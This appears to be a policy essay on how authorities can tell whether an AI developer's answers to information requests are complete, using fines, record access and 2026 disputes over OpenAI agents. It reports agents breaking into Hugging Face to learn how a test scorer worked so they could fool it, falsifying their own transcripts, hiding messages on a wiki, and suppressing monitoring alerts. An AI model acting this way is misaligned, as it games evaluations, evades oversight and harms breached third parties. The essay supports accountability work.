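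X Corp's omissions were much easier to find. In February 2023 the eSafety Commissioner sent Twitter 31 numbered questions, with answers due on 29 March. X Corp, which had absorbed Twitter by then, replied on the last day. Eight days later the regulator sent back a list of the gaps, and X Corp provided further answers on 5 May. Arab News' *Elon Musk's X loses Australia child protection compliance lawsuit* reports that the regulator originally fined the company A$610,500. X Corp contested the fine, arguing in part that the notice had gone to Twitter, but eventually admitted the breach.

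In May 2026 the eSafety Commissioner and X Corp proposed a penalty of A$650,000, and the judge approved it. Wheelahan (2026) explained in *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp (Civil Penalty)* that a penalty near the maximum would deter a large company and not be "simply a cost of doing business". X Corp had to answer only as far as it was able. Wheelahan noted that the parties could have argued at length about what that meant, but their agreement spared the court that argument.

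Euro Car Parks was the only company fined for not answering. The CMA may impose a fixed fine of up to £30,000 or 1% of turnover, whichever is higher. Using the parent company's turnover of £63.1 million, it calculated a ceiling of £630,934. It put the breach in its most serious category, judged the company highly culpable and set the fine at 75% of the ceiling. The CMA's *Final enforcement notice to Euro Car Parks Limited for failure to comply* states that the fine does not mean the CMA has accepted the company's eventual answers as complete. Staff were still reviewing them, and the CMA reserved the right to act if it later found something missing.

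### Whether the fines changed anything

The three European fines cannot show whether fines deter poor answers, because none of the companies had the example of a large fine under the current merger law when it answered. Facebook gave its misleading answers in 2014, Sigma-Aldrich in 2015 and GE in January 2017, and the Commission announced the first of the three fines in May 2017. It had fined companies for poor answers before, but under an older merger law with different rules for setting the amount. The three cases also cannot show how many other companies gave poor answers without being penalized.

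The British and Australian cases are a little more informative. Euro Car Parks had sent nothing by 20 October 2025, 46 days after its deadline, when the CMA gave it provisional notice of a fine. The first documents arrived two weeks later. One of the company's officers had checked that the notice was genuine, partly because it contained the word "enforcement". The size of the fine may have mattered less than somebody finally taking the notice seriously. X Corp, by contrast, sent its further answers after a letter that listed the gaps, before the regulator fined it.

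A credible threat therefore seems useful against a company that ignores an authority. A letter may be enough when the authority can see exactly what is missing. Neither case shows that fines can make a company disclose information the authority does not know exists.

### When withholding pays

AI developers face a higher maximum fine in Europe than GE did. Article 101 of the AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to Mondaq, this covers model providers that ignore a request for information, answer it inaccurately or incompletely, or give a misleading reply. The Commission can also fine providers for breaching other duties under the Act, so a provider that fails to report an incident could be fined even if nobody had asked about it. For companies that provide AI systems, the maximum fine for a poor answer to a national authority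 is €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. In the United States, neither an FTC civil investigative demand nor a California investigative subpoena carries a fine for an incomplete answer until the company has disobeyed a court order.

A ceiling says little about deterrence without an estimate of how likely the authority is to notice. In the simplest version of the calculation, let *G* be what a company gains by withholding something, *p* the chance that the authority finds out, and *F* the fine if it does. Withholding pays if

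*G* > *p* × *F*.

Suppose a developer with an annual turnover of €20 billion knows that a complete answer would delay its newest model by a week. The model brings in a tenth of its revenue, so the delay would cost about €38 million in sales, though less in profit. The maximum fine under Article 101 is €600 million. The table shows the expected cost of withholding, *p* × *F*, if the Commission imposed the maximum fine, half the maximum (as with Facebook), or 5% of it (as with GE).

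| Chance of detection | Maximum fine, €600 million | Half the maximum, €300 million | 5% of the maximum, €30 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | €300 million | €150 million | €15 million |
| 10% | €60 million | €30 million | €3 million |
| 2% | €12 million | €6 million | €0.6 million |

If the Commission always imposed the maximum fine, the developer would do better to answer fully if the chance of detection were above about 6%. With a fine of half the maximum, the threshold would be about 13%. A fine at GE's share of the maximum would be €30 million, which is less than the developer would gain from an incomplete answer, so it would not be enough even if detection were certain.

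In practice, a developer that gets caught may also lose customers, face lawsuits or have to delay the model anyway, and each of these makes withholding less attractive. It also has to estimate the chance of detection, and its managers may underestimate it. Some companies would answer honestly without any threat. But if the chance of detection is only 2%, the fine would have to be about €1.9 billion, more than three times the legal maximum, to outweigh a gain of €38 million.

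The Commission also has reasons to stay well below the maximum. In GE's case it considered the value of the deal and the relatively small share of GE's turnover that came from the business concerned. If it reasons the same way under the AI Act, a developer within a much larger company, such as Google's AI business, might pay far less than 3% of the group's turnover.

Fines also deter less if companies cannot predict them. The Commission called Sigma-Aldrich's breach intentional and "particularly grave", yet fined it about a seventh of what GE paid for negligence. Sigma-Aldrich was a much smaller company, which may partly explain the difference, but Vande Walle found no reason for it in the decision. Wheelahan treated predictability as a reason to approve the penalty that X Corp had agreed to, because other companies might then be more willing to admit their breaches.

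### One-off fines and daily fines

A one-off fine gives a company a reason to answer properly by the deadline, but much less reason to hurry once the deadline has passed. Under a daily fine, the company owes more for each further day it delays.

The CMA can charge £15,000 a day or 5% of daily turnover, whichever is higher. For the developer with €20 billion in annual turnover, the fine would be about €2.7 million a day. At that rate, the total would take 219 days to reach €600 million, the maximum one-off fine under the AI Act, so the daily fine is not obviously harsher. Its advantage is that the developer can always save money by answering sooner.

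The CMA dropped the daily fine against Euro Car Parks and called this a very substantial discount. At £15,000 a day, the fine would have reached £675,000 over the 45 days between the provisional notice and the last documents, more than the fixed fine.

Hidden omissions are harder to deal with, because the authority doesn't know that penalties should be accruing. Once it discovered the gap, it could backdate them to the original answer, and the developer would owe €1 billion for a year of concealment. But at a 2% chance of detection, the expected cost would be only €20 million, about half of what the developer gained by withholding.

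The Commission does not count back in this way in merger cases. It treated GE's breach as "instantaneous", meaning complete the moment GE submitted the form, although the length of a breach does affect the fine under Article 101. If the Commission applied its merger approach to misleading answers under the AI Act, a developer that hid an incident for three years would pay no more for the delay than one that hid it for three weeks. Wheelahan treated X Corp's breach as lasting until the company supplied the missing answers, and its short duration counted in the company's favour. That seems a better rule, since it gives a company that has already answered badly some reason to correct itself.

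But a fine that grows with time can also discourage a company from correcting its answer. Suppose the developer regrets its narrow answer and would owe €600 million if the Commission discovered it. With a 10% chance of discovery, the expected fine for keeping quiet is €60 million. Confessing would save money only if it brought a fine below that, which would require a discount of more than 90%. Facebook received a discount for admitting its breach and waiving some of its procedural rights, but only after the Commission had formally set out its objections. A discount at that stage saves officials time but doesn't help them discover breaches.

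American judges have less freedom to combine these approaches. In civil contempt, a daily fine is meant to make the holder obey, so it has to stop once the holder complies, as Dugan's $100 fine would have done. To impose a serious fine for past disobedience, a judge generally has to treat the contempt as criminal, with the protections of a criminal trial. Coercive fines therefore work best when the gap in an answer is already known. A company that has hidden a gap can hand over the missing records as soon as somebody finds it, which leaves the judge nothing to coerce, though the judge can still order the company to compensate the other side.

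### Executives and sanctions other than fines

A fine on a company may not affect the people who decided what to leave out. In the Sigma-Aldrich case, it may not even have affected the right shareholders. Merck completed the takeover in November 2015, and the fine came in May 2021. By then, Sigma-Aldrich's former shareholders had been paid for their shares, and the fine fell on a business that Merck owned.

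The CMA likewise fined Euro Car Parks but not its senior managers, although several of them were involved in the failure, including the decision to block the CMA's emails. The CMA held that the company was responsible for answering, whichever officer received the notice. GE's counsel signed a declaration that its form was true, correct and complete to the best of their knowledge, and the Commission fined only GE.

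Personal penalties would give the people who write an answer a reason to resist pressure to narrow it. American courts can already impose such penalties in some cases. One court ordered Rocklite's officers jailed, though the order was later annulled, and courts can sanction lawyers who sign discovery responses without a reasonable inquiry.

Personal liability could lead companies to choose signers who know very little. The hypothetical developer could keep using its head of public policy, who had heard of only one incident. Personal liability would work better if the signer had a duty to ask the engineers, or if it also covered whoever decided to exclude the other eleven events. It would be unfair to punish an engineer for a definition that the legal department chose without telling her.

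A fine also leaves the company with what it gained. Facebook kept WhatsApp because the Commission had already concluded that it would approve the deal even if Facebook could match the accounts. The European consumer organisation BEUC welcomed the fine but regretted that the Commission had not reconsidered its approval, according to Agence Europe's *Facebook fined EUR110 million for providing incorrect information when it acquired WhatsApp*. Sigma-Aldrich should have offered iCap for sale along with the rest of the business, but Vande Walle notes that Merck now appears to market it under another name.

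The AI Act gives the Commission stronger tools than a fine. Officials can evaluate a model themselves, require corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU, as Mondaq explains. If the developer with €20 billion in turnover earned a fifth of it in the EU, losing those sales for eight weeks would cost it about as much as the maximum fine. But a restriction would also hurt the businesses that use the model, so the Commission would probably need evidence of a safety problem as well as a poor answer.

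### Objections to relying on fines

The X Corp penalty illustrates the complaint that large companies can treat fines as a business cost. It was about 95% of the legal maximum of A$687,500, so Wheelahan could not have imposed a much larger one. Yet at the exchange rate in the Arab News report, it was roughly a thousandth of 1% of the $44 billion that Elon Musk paid for Twitter. Ceilings based on turnover largely solve this problem, provided that authorities set fines at a reasonable share of the ceiling.

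Heavy fines may also punish honest mistakes. The Commission could fine GE for negligence because the form was standard, the company was experienced and officials had asked about the same subject several times. None of that is likely to be true of the first requests under the AI Act. A developer that misread an unfamiliar question about "incidents" would have a better excuse than GE did. An authority might make allowances like those in the X Corp case, where Wheelahan took into account that the notice was the first of its kind sent to Twitter and that answering it took considerable time and resources.

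Companies might also protect themselves by sending too much. If leaving out one relevant record could cost €600 million, a cautious legal department might deliver two million agent transcripts and leave officials to find the incidents. The answer would be complete but hard to use, and the developer could truthfully say it had withheld nothing.

Sigma-Aldrich could have protected itself more easily by stating that its answer excluded research into packaging. The Commission might have disagreed with the exclusion, but it would have known to ask about it and would have found it hard to call the answer misleading. Developers can't be as sure that such a statement would protect them under Article 91 of the AI Act, because that article also covers incomplete answers. The Commission could reduce the incentive to over-produce by announcing that it will not fine companies for reasonable limits on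 their answers that they clearly disclose.

The most serious objection is that regulators are unlikely to detect an incomplete or misleading answer. The Commission learned about GE's turbine from a customer. It called the customer's intervention "coincidental" and admitted that it would probably not have discovered the error otherwise. It learned about iCap from Honeywell, which bought the rest of the business. Facebook revealed its own misleading answer when WhatsApp announced in 2016 that it might link users' phone numbers to their Facebook identities. No customer or buyer is in a position to report an incident inside an AI developer's own network.

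Supporters of larger fines can reply that a fine might change the company's internal discussion before it answers. A lawyer on Sigma-Aldrich's conference call could have used the risk of a much larger fine to argue for mentioning iCap. This may well help when the lawyers know about the missing information and disagree about disclosing it, but it helps less when they are confident that nobody outside will find out.

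In the formula, doubling the chance of detection deters as much as doubling the fine, but the law caps only the fine. For the developer with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum fine has an expected cost of €12 million at a 2% chance of detection, while half that fine has an expected cost of €30 million at a 10% chance. An authority that can find more of the omissions could therefore deter more of them with smaller fines.

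## The view that outsiders must examine the records themselves

A fine deters little if nobody learns what the answer left out. Another approach is to let an outsider read the underlying records instead of relying on the answer.

In the invented example, the developer reduced twelve incidents to one by choosing the definitions, dates, mailboxes and search word. An official with access to the tracker could ignore those choices and count the rows. She might still disagree with the company about whether a model is allowed to use a connection that an engineer left open by mistake, but both would know about the event. Affidavits, burdens of proof and fines can't directly give her this information, because the company still writes the answer.

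She would need a legal way to reach the tracker, though, and enough time and skill to tell whether the tracker itself was complete.

### Legal ways to reach the records

The mildest step is to question someone who knows the systems. A party to a US federal lawsuit can require a company to send a witness to testify on its behalf. The company picks the witness but has to prepare her with the information it knows or can reasonably obtain, so the head of public policy could not simply say that she had heard of one incident. However, the requester has to name the topics in advance, and the government's lawyers could hardly have listed Vercel's deletion queue before they knew it existed.

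A judge can also appoint a neutral person to look at records that the requester isn't allowed to see. A forensic examiner copies a device or account and searches the copy, as Dugan eventually ordered in the East St. Louis case. A special master, often a senior lawyer or retired judge, handles disputes that would take up too much of the judge's time. For example, a special master could read the eleven blacked-out rows of the tracker and recommend which of them the developer may withhold. Neutral review suits a developer with real secrets, though a forensic examination can be hard to get, as *Shipman* showed.

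Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a litigant enter the other side's property to inspect, test or sample things there. The rule is better suited to inspecting a damaged machine than a data centre. The drafting committee warned in 2006 that it does not give litigants a routine right of direct access to an opponent's computer systems, and the judge in *Venator* refused an on-site inspection.

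European competition officials can arrive unannounced, copy records and ask staff to explain them, before the company has had time to settle on a definition of "incident" that suits it. The AI Act provides a similar but narrower power. According to Mondaq, Article 75a lets the AI Office inspect premises and interview people about the AI systems that it alone supervises. For the models themselves, the Mondaq article describes evaluations rather than inspections. Officials also can't inspect premises outside Europe.

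Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model when the provider's answers to its requests were not enough. The Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, and it can ask for access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including the source code. A provider that obstructs the evaluation risks the same fine as one that ignores a request. But an evaluation shows how a model behaves in tests, and only the logs can show what its agents did on a particular night in July. The Commission might also have to argue over whether the Act covers a research model that the developer never put on the market.

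A requester can also ask third parties for any copies of the records they hold. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the July intrusion and announced that an AI agent was responsible before it knew whose model it was. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that outside researchers had found OpenAI's agents leaving messages for one another on a German wiki. The activity stopped abruptly after visits from people or entities with links to OpenAI, and the company had apparently chosen not to disclose it. However, third parties only have records of what reached them.

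The table shows the usual arrangements, which a judge or authority can often change. A protective order is a court order that limits who may see or use confidential material.

| Procedure | Who sees the records | Who usually pays | How the holder's secrets stay protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testimony from a company's witness | Nobody new, unless the lawyers use records as exhibits | Each side pays its own lawyers, and the requester pays for the recording | A protective order can cover the transcript |
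| Special master | The master, and the requester only if the judge allows it | The parties, in shares that the judge sets | The master reads disputed records privately |
| Forensic examiner | The examiner first, then the holder's lawyers | Whichever party the judge chooses, often the one at fault | The holder's lawyers can object before the requester sees a file |
| On-site inspection under Rule 34 | The requester's lawyers and experts | Each side pays its own people | The parties or the judge limit the systems and the visitors |
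| European inspection | Officials | Each side bears its own costs | Officials have a duty of confidentiality |
| Article 92 evaluation | Officials or the experts they appoint | Presumably the Commission pays its evaluators, and the provider bears the cost of giving access | Officials and experts have a duty of confidentiality |
| Demand to a third party | The requester | The third party, though a US court must protect it from significant expense | The third party or the developer can seek a protective order |

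### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI let three outsiders read records of the Hugging Face attack. Two worked for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and the third worked for Redwood Research, an AI-safety organisation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they spent six days on OpenAI's premises between 29 July and 16 August 2026. They took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, which they used to analyse the records.

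OpenAI set most of the terms. It defined the period as 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, mainly about which models took part, what instructions they had, how they reasoned and cooperated, and whether they tried to hide what they did. OpenAI asked for the question about whether the test's design had contributed. The agreement excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach and the company's own investigation. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. In return, the investigators could describe the scope and terms, and could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the text did not mention, which they stated it had not.

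Within those limits, OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' work, including raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged through an improvised message board. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

The investigators originally planned to visit for two days and read about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. They asked how the company had put the set together, and their second draft noted that the set might be incomplete. OpenAI invited them back twice. For the last visit, it searched instead for every agent in the test that had used the main message board, which added about a thousand transcripts.

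This was a successful use of discovery on discovery. OpenAI's first search was reasonable for finding the intruders but too narrow for studying how the agents cooperated. A litigant who asked the same question in court might first have had to show specific evidence of a failure, as the Sedona Conference recommends, and it is hard to see where the litigant would have found it.

The investigators then tested the new set by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They estimated from the results that the agents in their set had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages on the board. The test was possible because OpenAI had two separate records of the same events. An official could try a similar test on the developer in the invented example by checking whether every serious alert in the network logs has an entry in the tracker.

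#### What the outsiders added

According to The Decoder, OpenAI had reported in July that its agents broke into Hugging Face to steal solutions to a cybersecurity test. METR's investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so they could fool it. The investigators counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 in the attack. They also found that agents had worked on ways to falsify their own transcripts and succeeded on a small scale, which matters to anyone who plans to use such transcripts as evidence.

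OpenAI published a 37-page report on the same day as the outsiders' 91 pages (Fortune, 2026). The two overlap less than one might expect, because OpenAI's covered the period before the attack, including agents' unexpected use of the same software to communicate in May and an outage in early July. In its report, OpenAI acknowledged missing several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The outsiders had no mandate to look for missed warnings, so in this instance the company volunteered something awkward that they could not have reported.

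The outsiders had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. OpenAI said it had worked with external advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its understanding of the incident. Readers who want independent confirmation of OpenAI's account of its own failures therefore have to rely on advisers OpenAI chose.

#### What they could not check

The investigators could not question the main model behind the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it and blocked even its own researchers from accessing it. They also could not search OpenAI's systems directly. They asked for datasets, and OpenAI's staff retrieved them.

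The investigators accepted some important facts on OpenAI's word. OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts, and the investigators noticed no sign that it had. OpenAI also attested that no critical step in the incident took place between 26 June and 6 July. The investigators could not have confirmed this themselves, because they saw only one transcript from before 6 July.

Their remit did not cover whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Standard's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*, although it still considers the Hugging Face attack the most severe case. Three people could not have investigated all of that in six days, but an outsider who could choose the questions would surely have asked whether there were other victims.

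Many of the transcripts also ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), so the investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. The model sometimes adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and in one case it did not make clear that an agent's conduct was plainly malicious. Another analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data, and the investigators did not notice for some time. They did not catch the model lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

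### Access by consent

Anthropic committed in September 2026 to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reported that OpenAI was still finalising contracts with its assessors as of 9 October.

Both companies also signed a White House accord with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI at the end of September. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* describes it as a voluntary pledge that President Trump called "morally binding". The auditor's contract with the company will therefore largely determine what the auditor can demand.

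An outsider who reviews records with the company's consent can ask for anything but can't compel the company to provide it. If OpenAI had refused to supply the extra transcripts, METR could have said publicly that its access was restricted, which is a real threat to a company that wants credit for being open. That threat is weakest when the hidden records are most damaging, because the company would probably accept the embarrassment of a report that mentions restricted access, or not invite outsiders at all.

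A court could make such access binding. California is asking for court-ordered changes at OpenAI, and a judge who granted them could in principle order the company to admit an examiner and answer the examiner's requests. If OpenAI then shut the examiner out, it would risk contempt. The examiner would only need to prove that the company had refused something the order entitled her to see, which is much easier than proving that a particular answer was incomplete.

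### Keeping records that an outsider can trust

Access is of little use if the records are gone. On 6 July, after discovering that agents had taken control of the software that hosted their messages, OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of it. This was a sensible way to shut the agents out, but OpenAI attests that the switch also erased every message on the earlier board. On 4 August, 29 days after the messages were erased, a group of state attorneys general sent OpenAI the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), which listed, among other things, all materials about any earlier incident in which one of its models gained unauthorised access to a computer system.

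If a developer had to copy affected systems before cleaning them, an authority could still read such messages later. In July METR proposed that AI companies log incidents of misbehaviour systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, The Decoder reported. Under the proposal, independent researchers would ideally carry out these investigations, or at least review them. METR also wanted investigators to ask how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which the agreement with OpenAI did not cover.

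Copies can still be altered, by the company or by its agents. A common technical remedy is a tamper-evident log, which uses a hash function, a calculation that turns any amount of data into a short fingerprint. If *e*ₙ is the newest log entry and *h*ₙ₋₁ is the fingerprint from the entry before it, the company computes

*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, *e*ₙ).

Each fingerprint depends on all the earlier entries, so changing an entry from March would change every fingerprint from then on. The company could send the latest fingerprint to a regulator each evening. The regulator would learn nothing about the log's contents, so trade secrets would be safe, but if it later received the full log, it could recompute the fingerprints and see whether anyone had changed an entry.

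This technique can't show that the log was accurate or complete when the company made it. More than 7% of the transcripts that METR's investigators examined contained false entries, because an agent had run one command while making it look as though it ran another. The fingerprints would have preserved those false entries. The log may also omit events. OpenAI acknowledged that a configuration mistake in November 2025 had caused it to drop some audit records of activity on its developer platform. It had no alert for a fall in the number of records and learned of the problem from customers in February 2026. A regulator could look for such gaps by comparing the log with another record of the same activity, much as METR compared messages with transcripts.

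### Employees who could point to the records

An employee could save an authority most of this work by naming the undisclosed tracker, which would be about as specific as evidence of a gap can be. Investigators who already have access also depend on employees, as METR's did when they asked researchers how OpenAI had built its datasets.

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns. According to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Korbak said the company told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, but he said talking to METR was his job. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, which relied on the Wall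 Street Journal, reports that the company suspected the three of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher who had taken part in METR's investigation. All three deny breaking any rules.

Outsiders cannot judge this dispute from what the two sides have published. A company is entitled to protect its designs, and an outside investigator's visit does not authorise every later conversation with him. But other employees will have noticed the dismissals, and some may now say less to an investigator even when they are allowed to speak.

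Whistleblower laws generally protect reports to public authorities better than conversations with private researchers, so an employee who knows about the tracker is probably safest telling an authority. Employees may also be unsure whether an evaluator embedded in the company counts as an outsider. The evaluator's contract could settle this by stating which employees may speak freely to the evaluator and about what, and by barring the company from punishing them for doing so.

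### What it costs to look

OpenAI is searching about 50 petabytes of records for other unauthorised activity by its agents. The figure comes from a company blog post that Reuters reported. As plain text, that would fill something like 20 trillion pages. The review costs more than $500,000 a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), which cites the Guardian. By early August, OpenAI had scanned more than 7 billion logs and used 3 million hours of processor time, which experts told Fortune (2026) was worth $4 million to $15 million.

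METR's $400,000 in free credits would not pay for one day of that review. A state attorney general could not plausibly fund it for months, so a complete search by outsiders is realistic only if the developer pays for the computing. The developer could also run the searches on its own machines while the outsider chooses what to look for.

Random sampling is cheaper, but it is a poor way to find rare events. Suppose the invented developer's twelve incidents took place in twelve different test runs out of a million. If an official reads a random 1% of the runs, the chance that she finds at least one incident is

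1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 11%.

To raise it to 95%, she would have to read about 22% of the runs, or 220,000 transcripts. METR's sample of 100 messages was enough for its purpose because it would very probably have revealed a gap if 5% of the messages had been missing. For finding a handful of break-ins, the tracker, the security alerts and the complaints from other companies are better places to start.

Even a targeted search may take the developer a long time. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI's agents accessed a New South Wales government website in June, and OpenAI discovered this on 29 September. An official who inspected OpenAI in August with full powers might well have missed it too.

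Security is the most persuasive reason to limit outside access. METR (2026) disclosed that hackers had targeted it in early May, apparently for money and possibly to gain access to frontier models. In February, it had said that it already monitored logs for signs of intrusion and had its security tested at least once a year (METR, 2026). But every group that holds a developer's records is another target for thieves. Working on the developer's premises, as METR's investigators did, avoids much of this risk, but it makes investigators more dependent on the developer's equipment and goodwill. It also makes it harder to have a rival company's model read the transcripts, which would avoid relying on a model that took part in the attack.

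Trade secrets seem easier to manage. The investigators quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning in their private report to OpenAI. OpenAI allowed them to quote 30 in the public version, and they paraphrased others. An authority bound by confidentiality could read all the records and publish no more than the investigators did.

Few outsiders can do this work, and those who can need the companies to give them access. METR acknowledged that it depends on good relationships with developers. Its investigators knew that they might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, although they stand by their conclusions. Earlier, METR reported in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" had increased its confidence in its evaluation of GPT-5, so part of that outside check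 rested on the company's own answers. For its later evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text. Sato, who works at METR, defended this kind of review as reasonable for a public report "not intended as a robust formal oversight artifact".

An authority that can order access could choose the investigators itself, and they would worry less about being invited back. It could also go to METR instead of OpenAI and demand the private report, which contains 100 passages of raw reasoning. The authority might well learn more from that report than from another round of written questions to OpenAI. But developers will probably stop inviting outside investigators if they expect them to be subpoenaed, so an authority should be sure it can order its own inspection before it demands the report.

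## Can a requester tell that an AI developer's answer is incomplete?

The four views rest partly on different guesses about how often a requester can spot a gap in an answer. If requesters can spot most gaps, it is reasonable to make them prove that a gap exists, and moderate fines should deter most omissions. Otherwise, the holder has to explain how it searched, or an outsider has to read the records. Four disputes from 2026 offer some evidence, although much of it comes from only one side.

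A short answer may leave out details of an event the requester already knows happened. It may also leave out events that the developer knows about but is withholding, or events that the developer did not notice.

### California's count of more than 80

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September 2026 and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of that month. The California Department of Justice said the subpoena contained "additional questions", so the department had apparently asked some already. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company looked forward to providing information about the incident, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. The state sued on 16 November, less than seven weeks after serving the subpoena.

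The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered with "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages to outsiders that described selected security incidents in general terms. The state also alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, but admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

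The state could therefore find the gap by subtraction. If all 27 are among the 80, more than 53 incidents have no public description. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) noted that outside researchers had not found that many either. OpenAI gave the state's lawyers the number, so they didn't have to find a tracker or an engineer willing to talk.

Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", but IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* noted that these are OpenAI's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. An agent that broke into a government database and one that opened a web page it was supposed to avoid might both count as a loss of control. The state does not define that term in the opening of its complaint.

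OpenAI denies stonewalling. It says it has briefed the Attorney General's office several times and has not identified another incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). Pusateri told the Associated Press that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from its instructions or goals. He also said the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

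Both accounts could be largely true. OpenAI could have given several useful briefings without handing over the records behind them. By saying that no other incident was as severe as the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI also answered a different question from the one the state says it asked. OpenAI must have compared the other incidents with that attack to say this, so it presumably knows enough about them to describe them. The state can't check the comparison without those descriptions. The state disputes OpenAI's reassurance, citing a June incident in which an agent hacked into an Australian government portal for health statistics.

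Messages to outsiders are also unlikely to give a complete account. OpenAI has notified the organisations that its agents affected, and the redacted messages may well include some of those notices. Such a notice usually describes what happened to the recipient, so it would not cover an incident that stayed inside the company. The state alleges at least one serious incident of that kind, in which agents gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems.

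#### Why sue instead of enforcing the subpoena?

The opening of the complaint and the news coverage of the suit don't mention a petition to enforce the subpoena, but the state may still have filed one. If the state's account is right, it would have had a fairly good case for enforcement, because it alleges that OpenAI refused outright to give details. The wording of the Government Code fits an outright refusal better than an answer narrowed without notice. In Rocklite's case, a court ordered the company to produce its records three weeks after the subpoena.

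A lawsuit offers more than the documents, however. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that a judge could order OpenAI to monitor its agents better, and that discovery could produce a fuller account of what happened. California's Code of Civil Procedure also lets a judge compel a further answer when the first is evasive or incomplete, but the sections on investigative subpoenas contain no similar provision.

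The state gives up some advantages in return. OpenAI can object to each discovery request, demand documents and testimony from the state, and try to have the case dismissed before discovery gets far. Myrow, who has covered several cases against Silicon Valley companies, said such cases can show what happens inside the companies, but only if the parties do not settle before trial.

The state is not suing OpenAI for answering the subpoena badly. Its two claims are that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and that it created a public nuisance. The state wants $2,500 from each of the two named defendants for every violation of the competition law that it proves. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be

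80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000,

which is less than the reported daily cost of OpenAI's own review of its agents. A court could count violations differently, for example by the number of customers OpenAI misled, and the total could then be far larger. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations. No court had ruled on either claim as of 17 November, IBTimes UK reported.

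### When the developer does not know either

California's lawyers say the full scope of the problem is unknown because OpenAI has not answered their "detailed questions", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. That is probably only part of the reason. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of its agents in July only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later. The state cites this as evidence of poor monitoring, but it is also a reason to doubt that OpenAI could have given a complete answer, however willing it was.

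The Australian incident raises the same doubt. OpenAI reportedly discovered it only on 29 September, almost exactly when California served its subpoena, so a full and honest list sent to the state a week earlier would not have included it.

An authority therefore needs to know when a developer made its count, and it needs a later count for comparison. Even in a lawsuit, California's Code of Civil Procedure does not allow a written question to impose a continuing duty to update the answer, so the state would have to ask again. The federal rules, by contrast, generally require a party to correct an answer once it learns that the answer was materially incomplete.

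Developers also depend heavily on software to notice incidents. METR and similar organisations have told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on prompts to restrain them (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring, according to California's complaint. If a monitor misses an event, nobody enters it in the tracker. An engineer could search the tracker carefully and honestly swear to a number that is too low.

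### The publishers and the ChatGPT logs

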